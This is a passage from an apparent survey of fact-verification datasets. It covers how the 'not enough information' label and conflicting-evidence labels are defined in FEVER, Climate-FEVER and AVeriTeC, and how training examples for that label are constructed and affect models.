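| Showing that the claimant's source was not credible, such as satire | 14 | 18.7% |
| Finding no trusted evidence for the claim | 5 | 6.7% |
| Relying entirely on expert statements | 1 | 1.3% |

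One claim in the paper is that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. No reliable source would have reported that vaccine makers were not going to kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to write it. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it relied on a false premise, that the vaccines use squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. Another claim, that a terrorist in Barcelona was Barack Obama's cousin, came from a satirical article. A third gave illiteracy rates for women in Morocco. The journalists found no comparable statistics, and rejected the claim because it relied on a decade-old document from the American aid agency USAID.

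In 49 of the 75 cases (65.3%), the refutation worked only because the journalist knew what the claim was based on. Glockner and colleagues call this knowledge a "source guarantee". For instance, some people claimed, based on a piece of tax legislation, that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts in 2022. The legislation has no such provision, but it doesn't rule out spying under some other law, so it refutes the claim only for a reader who knows that the claimant was relying on it.

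Most programs search with the words of the claim, so they cannot find this out. They may retrieve the tax legislation, but given only the claim and that legislation, a program should answer NEI, and so should an annotator. Glockner and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because a program would have to determine that the shark claim is false before it could identify an article about squalene as the source of the error. Journalists avoid this problem by using context, which they get by tracing a claim across websites to its origin or by asking the person who made it.

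If Glockner and colleagues' figures hold more widely, annotators who compared claims with evidence alone would refute only about 27% of the claims that fact-checkers call false. With just 75 claims in the sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 37%. Sorting claims by strategy also takes judgement, since an article may use several, and the team checked agreement only in a pilot, in which two members agreed on nine claims out of ten. The study recorded only the strategies journalists used, and a journalist who has exposed a satirical source may not look for direct counter-evidence, so 27% probably understates how often such evidence exists.

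The same mismatch appears in the evidence of the Snopes corpus. Hanselowski and colleagues had annotators judge whether the extracts that Snopes quoted in its articles support or refute the claims. Glockner and colleagues report that most of the claims are false, yet more of the extracts support the claims than refute them. In 45.5% of cases the annotators found that an extract took no side. Fact-checking articles often quote the original rumour and similar ones, which agree with the claim. They also quote documents that undermine the rumour's reasoning without addressing the claim directly. A program trained on these extracts with the label "refuted" will learn to give that answer even when the evidence does not refute the claim.

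### Finding the verdict instead of the evidence

Searching the web can supply missing counter-evidence, but often because a fact-checker such as PolitiFact has already published a page refuting the claim. Glockner and colleagues looked for such pages among the search results in MultiFC. Of 16,244 claims with labels such as "false" or "misleading", 69.7% had at least one result that came from a fact-checking site or discussed the claim's accuracy. When the team read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims, they found the same problem in 32, so the true share is probably over three-quarters.

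They then trained a small language model to predict ratings from the search results without showing it the claim. On 2,103 PolitiFact claims that had both leaked and unleaked results, the model chose the correct rating out of six 57.6% of the time from the leaked results and 25.8% of the time from the others. The claims were the same in both tests, so the gap comes from the evidence. Most of the model's success on PolitiFact claims therefore depended on traces of the published verdict, which would not exist for a new claim.

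Of the 100 claims whose evidence the team read, 40 had unleaked results that supported the claim. For 35 of these, the supporting page was itself misinformation. The other five claims had come true after the fact-check. PolitiFact rates a statement on the information available when the speaker made it, so its rating can stay False even if later evidence supports the claim.

Glockner and colleagues checked ten datasets with real misinformation and found none whose evidence was both sufficient for the verdict and free of leaks. LIAR-PLUS, an extension of LIAR, takes its evidence from PolitiFact's own articles, so the evidence is sufficient but leaked. The Snopes corpus and PUBHEALTH use the sources that fact-checkers cited, which are not leaked but are insufficient for the verdict. PUBHEALTH includes only sources that are free to read, which excludes emails and pages behind a paywall.

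### A narrower question, on purpose

Researchers who use evidence-based labels can reply that they never meant to reproduce a journalist's verdict. Guo and colleagues consider it dangerous for programs to make claims as strong as "true" and "false", given the programs' known limitations. A program that returns NEI for the shark claim has correctly reported that its sources don't settle the matter, so a journalist knows to look for where the claim came from. Another person can also check a supported or refuted label by reading the same sentences, which isn't possible with a rating like "ridiculous". Glockner and colleagues accept much of this, saying that the limitations they describe matter for the specific aim of refuting new misinformation but do not devalue the datasets.

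This is a good defence of FEVER and SciFact, but not of converted datasets, because their labels still come from journalists who considered the speaker's sources, the context and the burden of proof. A program that does the narrower task of comparing claims with evidence will therefore lose points for some correct answers. If it answers NEI for Reid's claim about Romney's taxes, it will be marked wrong on a converted version of PolitiFact, where the gold label is refuted. It will also be marked wrong if it answers supported for the bakery's advertisement.

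One remedy is to have annotators relabel converted claims against stated evidence, as *AVeriTeC* did when it added a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Another is to check the claimant's premise as a separate claim. A list of ingredients can refute "COVID-19 vaccines contain squalene from sharks" without a source guarantee. Somebody still has to establish that the shark claim rests on that premise, so the dataset would have to record where each claim appeared and what the claimant offered in support. LIAR records the speaker and the occasion but not the speaker's reasons.

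## Climate-FEVER and AVeriTeC: adding a fourth label

An annotator who picks one of the three labels is answering two yes-or-no questions, whether any evidence supports the claim and whether any refutes it. The answers can combine in four ways, but the three labels don't cover the case where both are yes. For example, the newspaper cutting from May 1920 supports the claim that the bakery on Mill Street opened in 1920, and the town guide refutes it. An annotator who has both must decide which to trust or choose NEI, even though there is plenty of information.

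The philosopher Nuel Belnap worked out the logic of this situation in *A Useful Four-Valued Logic* (1977). He imagined a computer that answers questions using what several people have told it, some of whom may be wrong. For each statement, the computer records whether anyone has called it true and whether anyone has called it false.

| Does any evidence support the claim? | Does any refute it? | Belnap's value | Three-label scheme |
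|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true | supported |
| no | yes | false | refuted |
| no | no | neither | NEI |
| yes | yes | both | no label |

"True" here means only that someone has vouched for the statement and nobody has denied it. Belnap wanted a logic that could cope with conflicts because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. A computer that stored both dates for the bakery and reasoned in the ordinary way could derive any statement. In Belnap's logic, the conflict affects only statements that depend on the bakery's opening date.

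His rules also cover claims with several parts. Evidence supports "A and B" only if it supports both parts, but refuting either part is enough to refute the whole claim. If one part is supported and no evidence mentions the other, the claim therefore gets "neither".

Belnap ranked the four values by how much information they carry, with "neither" at the bottom, "true" and "false" in the middle, and "both" at the top. As long as nobody withdraws evidence, a claim can only move up. This is a good argument against labelling conflicts NEI, because a fact-checker who has no evidence should search further, while one who has conflicting evidence should find out which source is more reliable.

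### How Climate-FEVER turns sentences into a verdict

*CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020) applied FEVER's method to claims people had made about climate change. The researchers collected more than 3,000 claims from the web, in equal numbers from scientifically informed and climate-sceptic sources. Climate scientists then selected the 1,535 that were clear, complete and open to investigation. A typical web claim contains much more than FEVER's claim that global warming threatens the grey wolf. One example is that the UN's climate panel is misleading humanity about sea levels and that a cooling period is on its way.

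For each claim, a program searched the full text of Wikipedia and returned the five sentences it ranked most relevant. Annotators judged each sentence separately as supporting the claim, refuting it or not giving enough information. Diggelmann and colleagues turned these votes into a verdict in two steps:

1. Each sentence gets the label that most of its annotators chose, or NEI if the vote is tied.
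2. The claim is NEI if all five sentences are NEI. It is supported if at least one sentence supports it and none refutes it, refuted if at least one refutes it and none supports it, and *disputed* if there is at least one of each.

The second step applies Belnap's table to each claim's five evidence sentences. It produced 655 supported claims (43%), 253 refuted (16%), 474 NEI (31%) and 153 disputed (10%). One disputed claim is that an article in *Science* showed carbon dioxide rising 200 to 1,000 years after temperatures. The program found some sentences that support this claim and others that refute it.

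The first step turns disagreement between annotators into NEI labels. Each sentence had 2.4 annotators on average, and in six of the ten batches every sentence had exactly two, so any disagreement was a tie. According to the agreement figures for those six batches, the two annotators disagreed on 44% of the 4,595 sentences, or about 2,020. All of these became NEI, including any that one annotator thought supported the claim and the other thought refuted it, and they make up about four in ten of the dataset's NEI sentences. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.334 across batches (ranging from 0.09 to 0.52), well below the 0.488 that AmbiFC's annotators reached on whole passages.

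The tie rule does protect the second step, where a single mislabeled sentence can change the verdict. Suppose annotators correctly mark one sentence as supporting a claim, but have a 3% chance of wrongly marking each of the other four as refuting it. The chance that the claim would be labeled disputed by mistake is $1 - 0.97^4$, or about 11%. With two annotators, this would happen less often, because both must wrongly mark the same sentence as refuting before it counts.

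A claim can also be labelled disputed because it has several parts. Diggelmann and colleagues noticed that the retrieved sentences often cover only some aspects of a claim. If one sentence confirms the first half and another contradicts the second, the claim is labelled disputed even though the sources don't disagree. Under Belnap's rule for "and", this claim is refuted. Diggelmann and colleagues wrote that it is "impossible to assign a final verdict" and that they needed the claim labels only to measure a baseline, so they also published the label of every sentence.

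### One dataset with two NEI rates

Climate-FEVER has labels for both sentences and claims, and the mix of labels depends heavily on which set researchers use. Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, put eight data sources into one format and made two versions of Climate-FEVER.

| Version of Climate-FEVER | Items | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
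|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim paired with one sentence | 7,675 | 25% | 11% | 64% |
| Claim paired with all its sentences | 1,381 | 47% | 19% | 34% |

NEI is the most common label in the sentence version and supported is the most common in the claim version, so always guessing the most common label would be right on 64% of the sentence items but only 47% of the claim items. Neither version has a fourth label. The claim version's 1,381 items are one short of the 1,382 claims left after removing the disputed ones, so Pan and colleagues almost certainly dropped the disputed claims.

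NEI is rarer among claims than among sentences because a claim is labelled NEI only if all five of its sentences are. NEI makes up 64% of sentence labels, so if the sentences were independent, only $0.64^5$, or 11%, of claims would be NEI. The actual share is 31% of the 1,535 claims, which means that sentences retrieved for the same claim tend to get the same label. Wikipedia has a lot of material on the subjects of some claims and little on others.

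The verdict also depends on how many sentences the program retrieves. If it had returned ten sentences per claim instead of five, and annotators had judged the first five the same way, some NEI claims would have become supported or refuted, and some supported or refuted claims would have become disputed. No claim could have moved in the opposite direction, because extra sentences can add support or refutation but cannot remove it, which is also why claims only move up in Belnap's ranking. NEI in Climate-FEVER therefore means that the five retrieved sentences do not settle the claim, which is the passage reading of NEI, whereas FEVER uses the corpus reading.

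The figure of 7,675 for Climate-FEVER counts claim-sentence pairs, five for each of its 1,535 claims, but it is often mistaken for the number of claims. Usmanova and colleagues, who compare systems on both Climate-FEVER and AVeriTeC, make this mistake. The original paper also describes batches of "770 claims" that must have been 770 sentences for 154 claims. Anyone who treats the pairs as separate claims and splits them at random into training and test sets will put some of the same claims in both.

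Researchers also describe the rule for labelling claims differently. *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation* (2021) states that a claim's label is the majority vote over its five sentences. A claim with one supporting sentence and four NEI sentences would then be NEI, but it is supported under the rule that Diggelmann and colleagues published. A majority vote would also label a claim with three supporting sentences and two refuting ones as supported, when the published rule makes it disputed.

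Researchers have made little use of the disputed label. Diggelmann and colleagues left out the 153 disputed claims when they tested a model trained on FEVER, because FEVER has no such label. Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checker can return "conflicting evidence" as a verdict, but they counted this verdict as NEI on the two datasets with three labels. The conversion is convenient, but it gives conflicting evidence and insufficient evidence the same label, although they are at the top and bottom of Belnap's ranking.

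### AVeriTeC: questions and answers from the web

*AVeriTeC* introduced a dataset of 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators relabelled each claim from evidence instead of converting the journalists' ratings, in a process designed to show whether that evidence was sufficient.

One annotator read the journalists' article and rewrote the claim so that it made sense on its own. For example, "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" became a claim about Nigeria. A second annotator broke the fact-check into questions, answered them from web pages and chose a label. These pages had to predate the claim and could not include the fact-check itself, which guards against the leaks that Glockner and colleagues found in MultiFC. A third annotator saw only the claim, its details, and the questions and answers, and also chose a label. If the two labels differed, new annotators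 repeated both steps, and if the labels still differed, the claim was dropped.

About a quarter of the claims needed the second round. The third annotator often found too little evidence to judge claims that the second had labeled supported or refuted. People who had read the fact-check tended to overestimate how much their questions and answers proved.

The questions also let annotators record why they treated a lack of evidence as significant. One false claim was that India's central bank had banned 2,000-rupee notes. No source would report that the bank had not made this announcement, so the annotator first asked how the bank announces changes to the currency. The annotator found that it publishes all official communication on its website, then checked the website for the ban. A failed search alone would prove little, but the first question and its answer show other readers why the ban's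 absence from the website counts against the claim.

Annotators chose from four labels, one of them "not enough evidence", which is AVeriTeC's name for NEI. The guidelines define them roughly as follows.

| Label | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The arguments and evidence support the claim | North Korea blew up the office used for talks with South Korea |
| Refuted | The arguments and evidence contradict the claim | Poland has had no terror attacks (it had none before 2015 but some later) |
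| NEI | The evidence indicates that suitable evidence cannot be found, or leaves part of the claim open | Kenya's COVID-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | The claim is misleading because evidence conflicts or because it leaves out important context, but the evidence does not explicitly refute it | Alice has never lost an election (she has only ever run unopposed) |

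For the Kenyan claim, the annotator found no earlier curfew, but records of one might exist offline. The guidelines advise annotators to choose NEI if they have any doubt. As in FEVEROUS, they may label "Shakira is Canadian" refuted. If journalists rated a claim false only because nobody had produced evidence for it, as with Harry Reid's claim about Mitt Romney's taxes, annotators are to choose NEI unless other evidence makes the claim unlikely.

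Belnap's rules for "and" match AVeriTeC's instructions for claims whose parts annotators could not separate. Under both, a claim with one supported part and one NEI part is NEI, and a claim with one refuted part and one NEI part is refuted.

### How well did AVeriTeC's annotators agree?

A second group of annotators found their own evidence for 100 of the claims and labelled them again. AVeriTeC's headline agreement figure is a kappa of 0.619, which the paper calls substantial. It uses a version of kappa that assumes chance would produce all four labels equally often, so the expected agreement $p_e$ is 0.25. Solving for the observed agreement gives

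$$p_o = 0.619 \times (1 - 0.25) + 0.25 \approx 0.71$$

Two annotators therefore chose the same label about 71% of the time. Fleiss kappa, which takes account of how many claims are refuted, is only 0.503. This is the figure to compare with FEVER's 0.68, because FEVER used the same measure. Agreement on the claims that journalists publish would probably be lower still, because these 100 claims had already passed the check in which two annotators had to agree.

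Some of the gap exists because AVeriTeC's task is harder. FEVER's annotators looked for evidence in one encyclopedia, while AVeriTeC's searched the entire web, where two people can easily find different pages. But a fourth label also gives annotators another way to disagree.

AVeriTeC's labels are very uneven because fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that look false. The dataset reduces the imbalance by including every claim rated true in the period it covers. Later editions have new test sets, and the 2026 edition uses claims that combine text with an image.

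| Test set | Claims | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Conflicting/cherry-picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2023) | 1,000 | 25.5% | 62.0% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Added in 2024 | 1,215 | 17.3% | 66.5% | 12.1% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 1,000 | 22.2% | 71.9% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| 2026, with images | 352 | 13.9% | 78.1% | 6.0% | 2.0% |

### Does "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" describe one thing?

The fourth label combines "conflicting evidence", which means that the sources disagree with one another, and "cherry-picking", which means that the claim leaves something out. Either can occur without the other. In the bakery's case, the cutting and the guide conflict, but someone who repeats the 1920 date isn't hiding anything. In Alice's case, every source agrees that she won all her elections and that nobody ran against her, so Belnap's value is "true" even if the claim leaves out the lack of opponents.

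The paper's main example shows how broadly the label can be applied. The claim, from November 2020, is that the USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. According to the evidence, emissions fell 12%, from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, and carbon dioxide emissions then rose 3.4% in 2018. These figures are consistent with each other. Even if all greenhouse gases rose by 3.4% in 2018, that would undo only about a quarter of the earlier fall. The annotator nevertheless chose the fourth label, explaining that emissions had gone up again and that the claim doesn't specify which years it means. Another reader could reasonably call the claim supported.

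The label is also unfair to some speakers. The guidelines define it as a kind of misleading claim, so a person who accurately reports one of two conflicting studies gets the same label as a politician who hides the inconvenient part of a statistic.

*AVeriTeC* gives several reasons for the label. Its claims are about real events, unlike FEVER's artificial claims, and sources that interpret those events differently can "legitimately disagree". The paper separates this from disagreement over wording, such as whether a stadium that holds 40,000 people holds "many", which rewriting the claims was meant to remove. It also points out that good fact-checkers explain why a claim misleads, and each claim in AVeriTeC comes with a short written justification. A reader can therefore learn from it whether the sources disagreed or the claim left something out, which the label does not distinguish.

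This is a reasonable defence for human readers, but most programs are scored on the label. Splitting the fourth label into two would be hard, though, because only about 196 claims in the training set and 17 in the 2025 test set have it.

An experiment in the paper tests whether Belnap's "both" can stand in for the fourth label. A small language model judged whether each question-answer pair supported the claim, refuted it or was irrelevant. If at least one pair supported the claim and at least one refuted it, the program assigned the label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Even with the annotators' own evidence, this label was correct only 10% of the time. Its F1 was 0.15, compared with 0.74 for refuted, 0.59 for NEI and 0.48 for supported.

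Much of the trouble came from the model, which often marked answers as refuting a supported claim when they only added context. Its training examples encouraged such mistakes because they treated every question attached to a refuted claim as evidence against the claim, and left out claims with the fourth label. But even a perfect model would have missed cases such as Alice's, because no single answer refutes the claim.

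### Results on the two rare labels

AVeriTeC became the basis for yearly competitions. Their main measure, the AVeriTeC score, counts a correct label only if the program's evidence also matches the annotators' evidence closely enough. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first competition, which had 21 entries. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports on the second, which limited its seven entrants to openly available models, a single graphics processor and one minute per claim. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest edition, in which six teams reached the final test.

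| Average score by correct label | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Conflicting/cherry-picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2025 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2026 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The rules for matching evidence changed each year, so the rows are not comparable. The 2024 averages also include the organisers' baseline. Within each row, scores on the two rare labels are a small fraction of those on the other labels.

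In 2025, no program scored above 0.1 on either rare label. The best score on the 17 conflicting claims in the test set was 0.06, or one correct answer, which two teams achieved. The other five teams got none right. The winning program, from the Czech team CTU AIC, earned four points on the 42 NEI claims. A team called EFC assigned the rare labels by measuring how similar the retrieved text was to the claim, without having a language model read the text. This helped make its program the fastest, at seven seconds per claim, but it scored zero on both labels.

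Finding the wrong evidence explains only part of these failures. Akhtar and colleagues had volunteers, mostly from the competing teams, read samples of the evidence that programs had retrieved and choose labels themselves. When the volunteers judged the evidence insufficient, the programs had answered refuted 41% of the time, supported 30% and NEI 24%. When they judged it conflicting or cherry-picked, the programs had answered refuted 65% of the time and agreed with them 6% of the time. The same exercise in 2024 found a similar tendency to answer refuted. The samples were small, but they show programs and people reaching different verdicts from the same text.

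The scoring encourages teams to ignore the two rare labels, NEI and conflicting evidence, since a team that never uses them gives up at most 6% of the points on the 2025 test set. Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe this as a common strategy. In 2024 one team, Papelo, blocked its program from using the rare labels, saying its language model chose them too often, and finished fifth. Another 2024 team, Dunamu-ml, had the best score on NEI claims, 0.31, but scored only 0.50 on refuted ones. It tied overall with CTU AIC, which scored 0.10 on NEI and 0.58 on refuted. Ignoring the rare labels was not necessary to win, as the 2024 winner, TUDA_MAI, did somewhat better than most teams on both, with 0.12 on NEI and 0.19 on conflicting claims.

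All the teams in the 2026 final let their programs use the four labels, and two explained each label in the program's instructions, but the results were hardly better. The winning team, HUMANE, scored 0.55 overall and 0.29 on conflicting claims, but 0 on NEI. The organisers' baseline came last overall with 0.11 but had the highest NEI score, 0.19. Cao and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the difficulty of reasoning over conflicting evidence and partly to the small number of examples. The test set has about 21 NEI claims and seven conflicting ones, so HUMANE's 0.29 represents two correct answers, and a third would have raised it to 0.43.

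## How the "not enough information" examples are made

FEVER's NEI claims come without evidence, so anyone who trains a program on them has to find some text to put beside each one.

A "not enough information" (NEI) example pairs a claim with evidence that neither supports nor refutes it. For the claim that the bakery on Mill Street opened in 1920, that evidence could be a blank page, an article about whales, a review of the bakery's rye bread, or the town guide with the opening date cut out. If the NEI examples in the training data all use blank pages, a program can label them correctly just by checking whether the page is blank, but that check won't help it label the review.

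### Random sentences or related ones?

Thorne and colleagues faced this problem when they trained FEVER's baseline in 2018. In one version of the training data, they filled in the missing text with a random sentence from Wikipedia. In the other, they used a sentence from the page that the baseline's search ranked closest to the claim. They trained the same inference model on each version and compared the results on the development set.

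| Accuracy on development claims | Trained with random sentences | Trained with sentences from the nearest page |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the gold evidence | 88.00% | 80.82% |
| Full system, label only | 50.37% | 52.09% |
| Full system, label and evidence | 23.53% | 32.57% |

The model trained on random sentences does better in the first row and much worse in the last. The first test presumably paired NEI claims with text by the same method as in training. A random Wikipedia sentence almost never concerns the subject of the claim, so the model could identify NEI claims from the mismatch. In the full system, the search step usually returns sentences about the claim's subject, even when they neither support nor refute the claim. The model's training data had no NEI examples like that, and it labelled many of these claims supported or refuted.

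The middle row, which counts only the label, complicates this explanation because the two models are less than two points apart. The model trained on random sentences must therefore have made up for most of the NEI claims it missed by getting more supported and refuted labels right. It often did so without the right evidence, since requiring evidence lowered its score by 27 points and the other model's by 20. The FEVER score gives no credit for such labels, so most of the nine-point gap in the last row depends on the scoring rule. The reversal also didn't appear with a simpler model based on word counts, which scored about 19% in the full system with either kind of sentence.

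Competitors in the 2018 shared task devised their own methods. *Uni-DUE Student Team* (2018) describes a program that looked for Wikipedia pages whose titles contained a word from the claim and took a random sentence from one of them. If it found no such page, it used a random page. This method falls between Thorne and colleagues' two, since a page whose title shares a word with the claim may be about the same subject or an unrelated one. The team scored 39.27% on the development claims, compared with 31.27% for the baseline, but its search was also much better, so the higher score is only weak evidence that its way of making examples helped.

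### Six kinds of missing evidence

Qiu and colleagues experimented with the choice of text, grouping NEI examples by how they were made. The main groups are below, illustrated with the bakery example.

| Family | Text beside the NEI claim | For the bakery claim |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | A blank or a fixed "no evidence" marker | A blank page |
| Random | Text about something unrelated | An article about whales |
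| Position-biased | Indecisive sentences from predictable places in a document | The first sentence of the town guide |
| Near-miss | Text that shares many words with the claim but does not settle it | The review of the rye bread |
| Cited but not a rationale | Text from a document cited for the claim, without the deciding sentence | The town guide's page on the bakery's owners |
| Missing step | Some of the facts that the claim depends on, with one removed | If the claim is that the bakery opened in the year the town hall burned down, only the date of the fire |

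The fifth family resembles the negative examples Wadden and colleagues used to train SciFact's baseline to pick out evidence. Some were cited abstracts that didn't settle the claim, and others were sentences that weren't evidence for or against it, taken from abstracts that did settle it.

Qiu and colleagues built five versions of SciFact, one for each family except the missing step. Every version had the same test claims (76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI), and only the text beside the NEI claims changed. They trained a DeBERTa model on each version and tested each one on all five. No claim appeared in both training and testing. The table gives the F1 for the NEI label, averaged over three training runs.

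| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random | Near-miss | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

The model trained on placeholders was perfect on placeholders but never right about NEI when the text was related to the claim. To check that this result didn't depend on one model or one run, Qiu and colleagues repeated the placeholder training five times each with DeBERTa and two similar models, RoBERTa and SciBERT, using different random starting points. All fifteen runs scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on near-miss and cited text.

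That result makes sense, because a model that has seen NEI only beside a blank hasn't been trained to use the label for anything else. Qiu and colleagues chose placeholders as an easy case, but a developer who trains a model on FEVER's NEI claims unchanged is also using placeholders. The row for random text is more useful in practice, because FEVER's creators tried that method. A model trained on random text has an NEI score of 0.995 when tested on random text, but only 0.445 and 0.294 on related text, for much the same reason that FEVER's baseline failed in 2018.

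Models trained on related text did worse on the supported and refuted labels, which the NEI scores don't show. From the macro-F1 that Qiu and colleagues report for each model on its own kind of test, the average F1 for these two labels works out at 0.58 after training on random text, 0.46 after near-miss text and 0.29 after cited text. The last two models probably answered NEI too often, which helps them find NEI claims but hurts them on the other two labels.

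### The length of the text

In the table, the model trained on placeholders did very well on position-biased text, even though that text consists of real sentences. Length may be the reason. Qiu and colleagues' averages imply that the evidence for supported and refuted claims is about 265 tokens (words or parts of words) long, while the position-biased text has about 23 and a placeholder has two. The random, near-miss and cited texts all have between 180 and 225. A model could therefore do well on both placeholders and position-biased text by answering NEI whenever the text is short.

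Another of their tests supports this. They took 114 single sentences, averaging 24 tokens, that two annotators had confirmed were insufficient. The sentences came from the same abstracts as the decisive evidence. DeBERTa, trained on placeholders, correctly labeled 90% of them NEI, although it had failed on every long text. RoBERTa got 53% right and SciBERT none, so the models had not all learned the same shortcut.

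The drop to zero therefore happens with longer related text, not with all related text. A high score on the short sentences doesn't show understanding. After training on position-biased text, SciBERT answered NEI on all 114 short sentences, but when Qiu and colleagues gave it the decisive evidence for the same claims, it was right less than 1% of the time.

### Do the hard examples deserve the label?

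Text closely related to a claim may turn out to settle it. Volunteers in Thorne and colleagues' competition found such cases among FEVER's NEI claims. In SciFact, the label covers only the cited abstract, so a search may well find another abstract that contains the answer.

Qiu and colleagues had two people check 250 near-miss and cited examples. The evidence was insufficient in 223, but it supported the claim in 14 and refuted it in 13, so about one in nine of these hard examples had been mislabeled. The two checkers agreed on the label for 94% of the examples (kappa 0.73), but they agreed on why the evidence fell short only 55% of the time. The possible reasons were that it was only broadly on topic, was a near miss, or contained only part of what was needed.

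Removing off-topic examples left 195 hard ones, of which only 54 belonged to claims held out of training. On those 54, the DeBERTa model trained on placeholders never predicted NEI. It labelled 87% of them supported and 13% refuted, and gave NEI an average probability of 1.3%. Recall was 0.22 with training on random text, 0.69 with near-miss text, and 0.68 with cited text.

With only 54 cases, a model that scored zero could still have a true rate as high as 6.6%, and the likely range for the near-miss model is 0.59 to 0.79. The sample is large enough to distinguish complete failure from partial success, but not to rank the two better models. All 54 cases are NEI, so a program that always answered NEI would score 1. Qiu and colleagues chose the examples for being hard, so the set doesn't show how common such cases are in practice.

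Most of the evidence comes from SciFact. The FEVER test was smaller and used a word-counting model, and the HoVer test used NEI examples made by removing one needed fact. Models trained on placeholders again scored 1.000 on placeholders, but 0.000 on near-miss text in FEVER and on examples with a missing fact in HoVer. One HoVer claim was that Brett Herron's rugby team competes in two named competitions. The evidence lacked a fact needed to confirm this, but the model labeled the claim supported with a probability of 98%. Nobody checked the HoVer examples by hand, so some claims may be decidable without the missing fact.

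### Mixing the kinds, and spoiling a good model

The obvious remedy is to train on several families at once. Qiu and colleagues tried three mixtures with DeBERTa.

| Training mixture | NEI F1, near-miss | NEI F1, cited | Recall on the 54 checked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder, random and position-biased | 0.379 | 0.273 | 0.178 |
| Near-miss and cited | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.770 |
| All five families | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.915 |

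Training on a wider variety of easy families did not help, but training on all five families worked better than using the hard ones alone. Even the model trained on all five scored about 0.90 on the easy families and 0.80 on the hard ones. A single NEI score would fall between these, depending on the test's mix of easy and hard examples.

Larger language models don't need this training, because they can label claims from instructions alone. Qiu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. With no extra training, it recognised 52 of the 54 checked cases as NEI, a recall of 0.963. This is partly because it overused the label. It labelled 45% of the main test claims NEI, when the correct share was 35%, and 9% refuted, when the correct share was 23%.

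They then trained it further on 831 SciFact examples, changing only the text paired with the 294 NEI claims among them. After training on placeholders, its recall on the checked cases dropped to 0.011, about three correct answers in 270 attempts over five runs. Its score on placeholders rose from 0.847 to 1.000, so a developer who tested only on placeholders would have concluded that the training worked.

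Training on near-miss and cited text gave a recall of 0.900, and training on all five families gave 0.856. The untrained model had a higher recall, 0.963, but both trained models were better overall. The model trained on all five families answered NEI on 34% of the main test claims, almost exactly the right share, and its F1 on refuted claims rose from 0.53 to 0.80.

Qiu and colleagues tested one small model on one dataset with one training method, so their results don't show whether larger or newer models would lose the ability as easily. They had also planned to include Llama-3.1-8B but dropped it because its answers changed too much when they listed the labels in a different order.

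### Cutting a piece out of good evidence

Another way to make NEI examples is to remove parts of evidence known to be sufficient. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* and tested whether models detected the omissions, using FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC, a dataset built from factual edits to Wikipedia. They deleted either a whole sentence or a grammatically optional part of one, such as a date, a number, an adjective or a subordinate clause.

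One FEVER claim is that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*, and the evidence says that the screenplay "was heavily revised" by several people, including him. Without "heavily", the sentence still reads well and shows that he revised the screenplay, but not how much.

Atanasova and colleagues trained three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on the full evidence and kept only the claims that all three labelled correctly. They then removed part of the evidence and collected 3,000 of the shortened examples: 1,000 where all three models predicted that the remaining evidence was sufficient, 1,000 where all three predicted that it was insufficient, and 1,000 where their predictions differed. Three people judged each example, and their agreement (a kappa of 0.81) was higher than for FEVER's own labels. This is plausible, because judges who can see exactly what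 was removed have an easier question to answer.

People agreed with the models in 972 of the 1,000 cases where all three judged the evidence insufficient, but found that something necessary was missing in 430 of the 1,000 where all three judged it still sufficient. The 43% is not an overall error rate, since the researchers took equal numbers from each group, but it shows that all three models can overlook the same gap. The problem was worst when a whole sentence was missing from HoVer's evidence, where 156 of the 200 examples that the models accepted were insufficient. HoVer's claims need several facts, and the remaining sentences can still look like a good match.

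Detection also depended on what was missing, with the models catching 63% of the cases that lacked a necessary date but only 21% of those that lacked an adverb or similar modifier. A year in a claim gives a model something specific to look for in the evidence, while a word like "heavily" doesn't, and an evidence sentence without that word still matches much of the claim.

They also gave the models evidence belonging to a different claim, choosing the text with the most words in common. The models correctly answered NEI far more often in this case, for example 82% to 85% of the time on FEVER. A model can thus be good at detecting mismatched evidence but poor at detecting incomplete evidence, and a test built only from mismatched evidence would miss that weakness.

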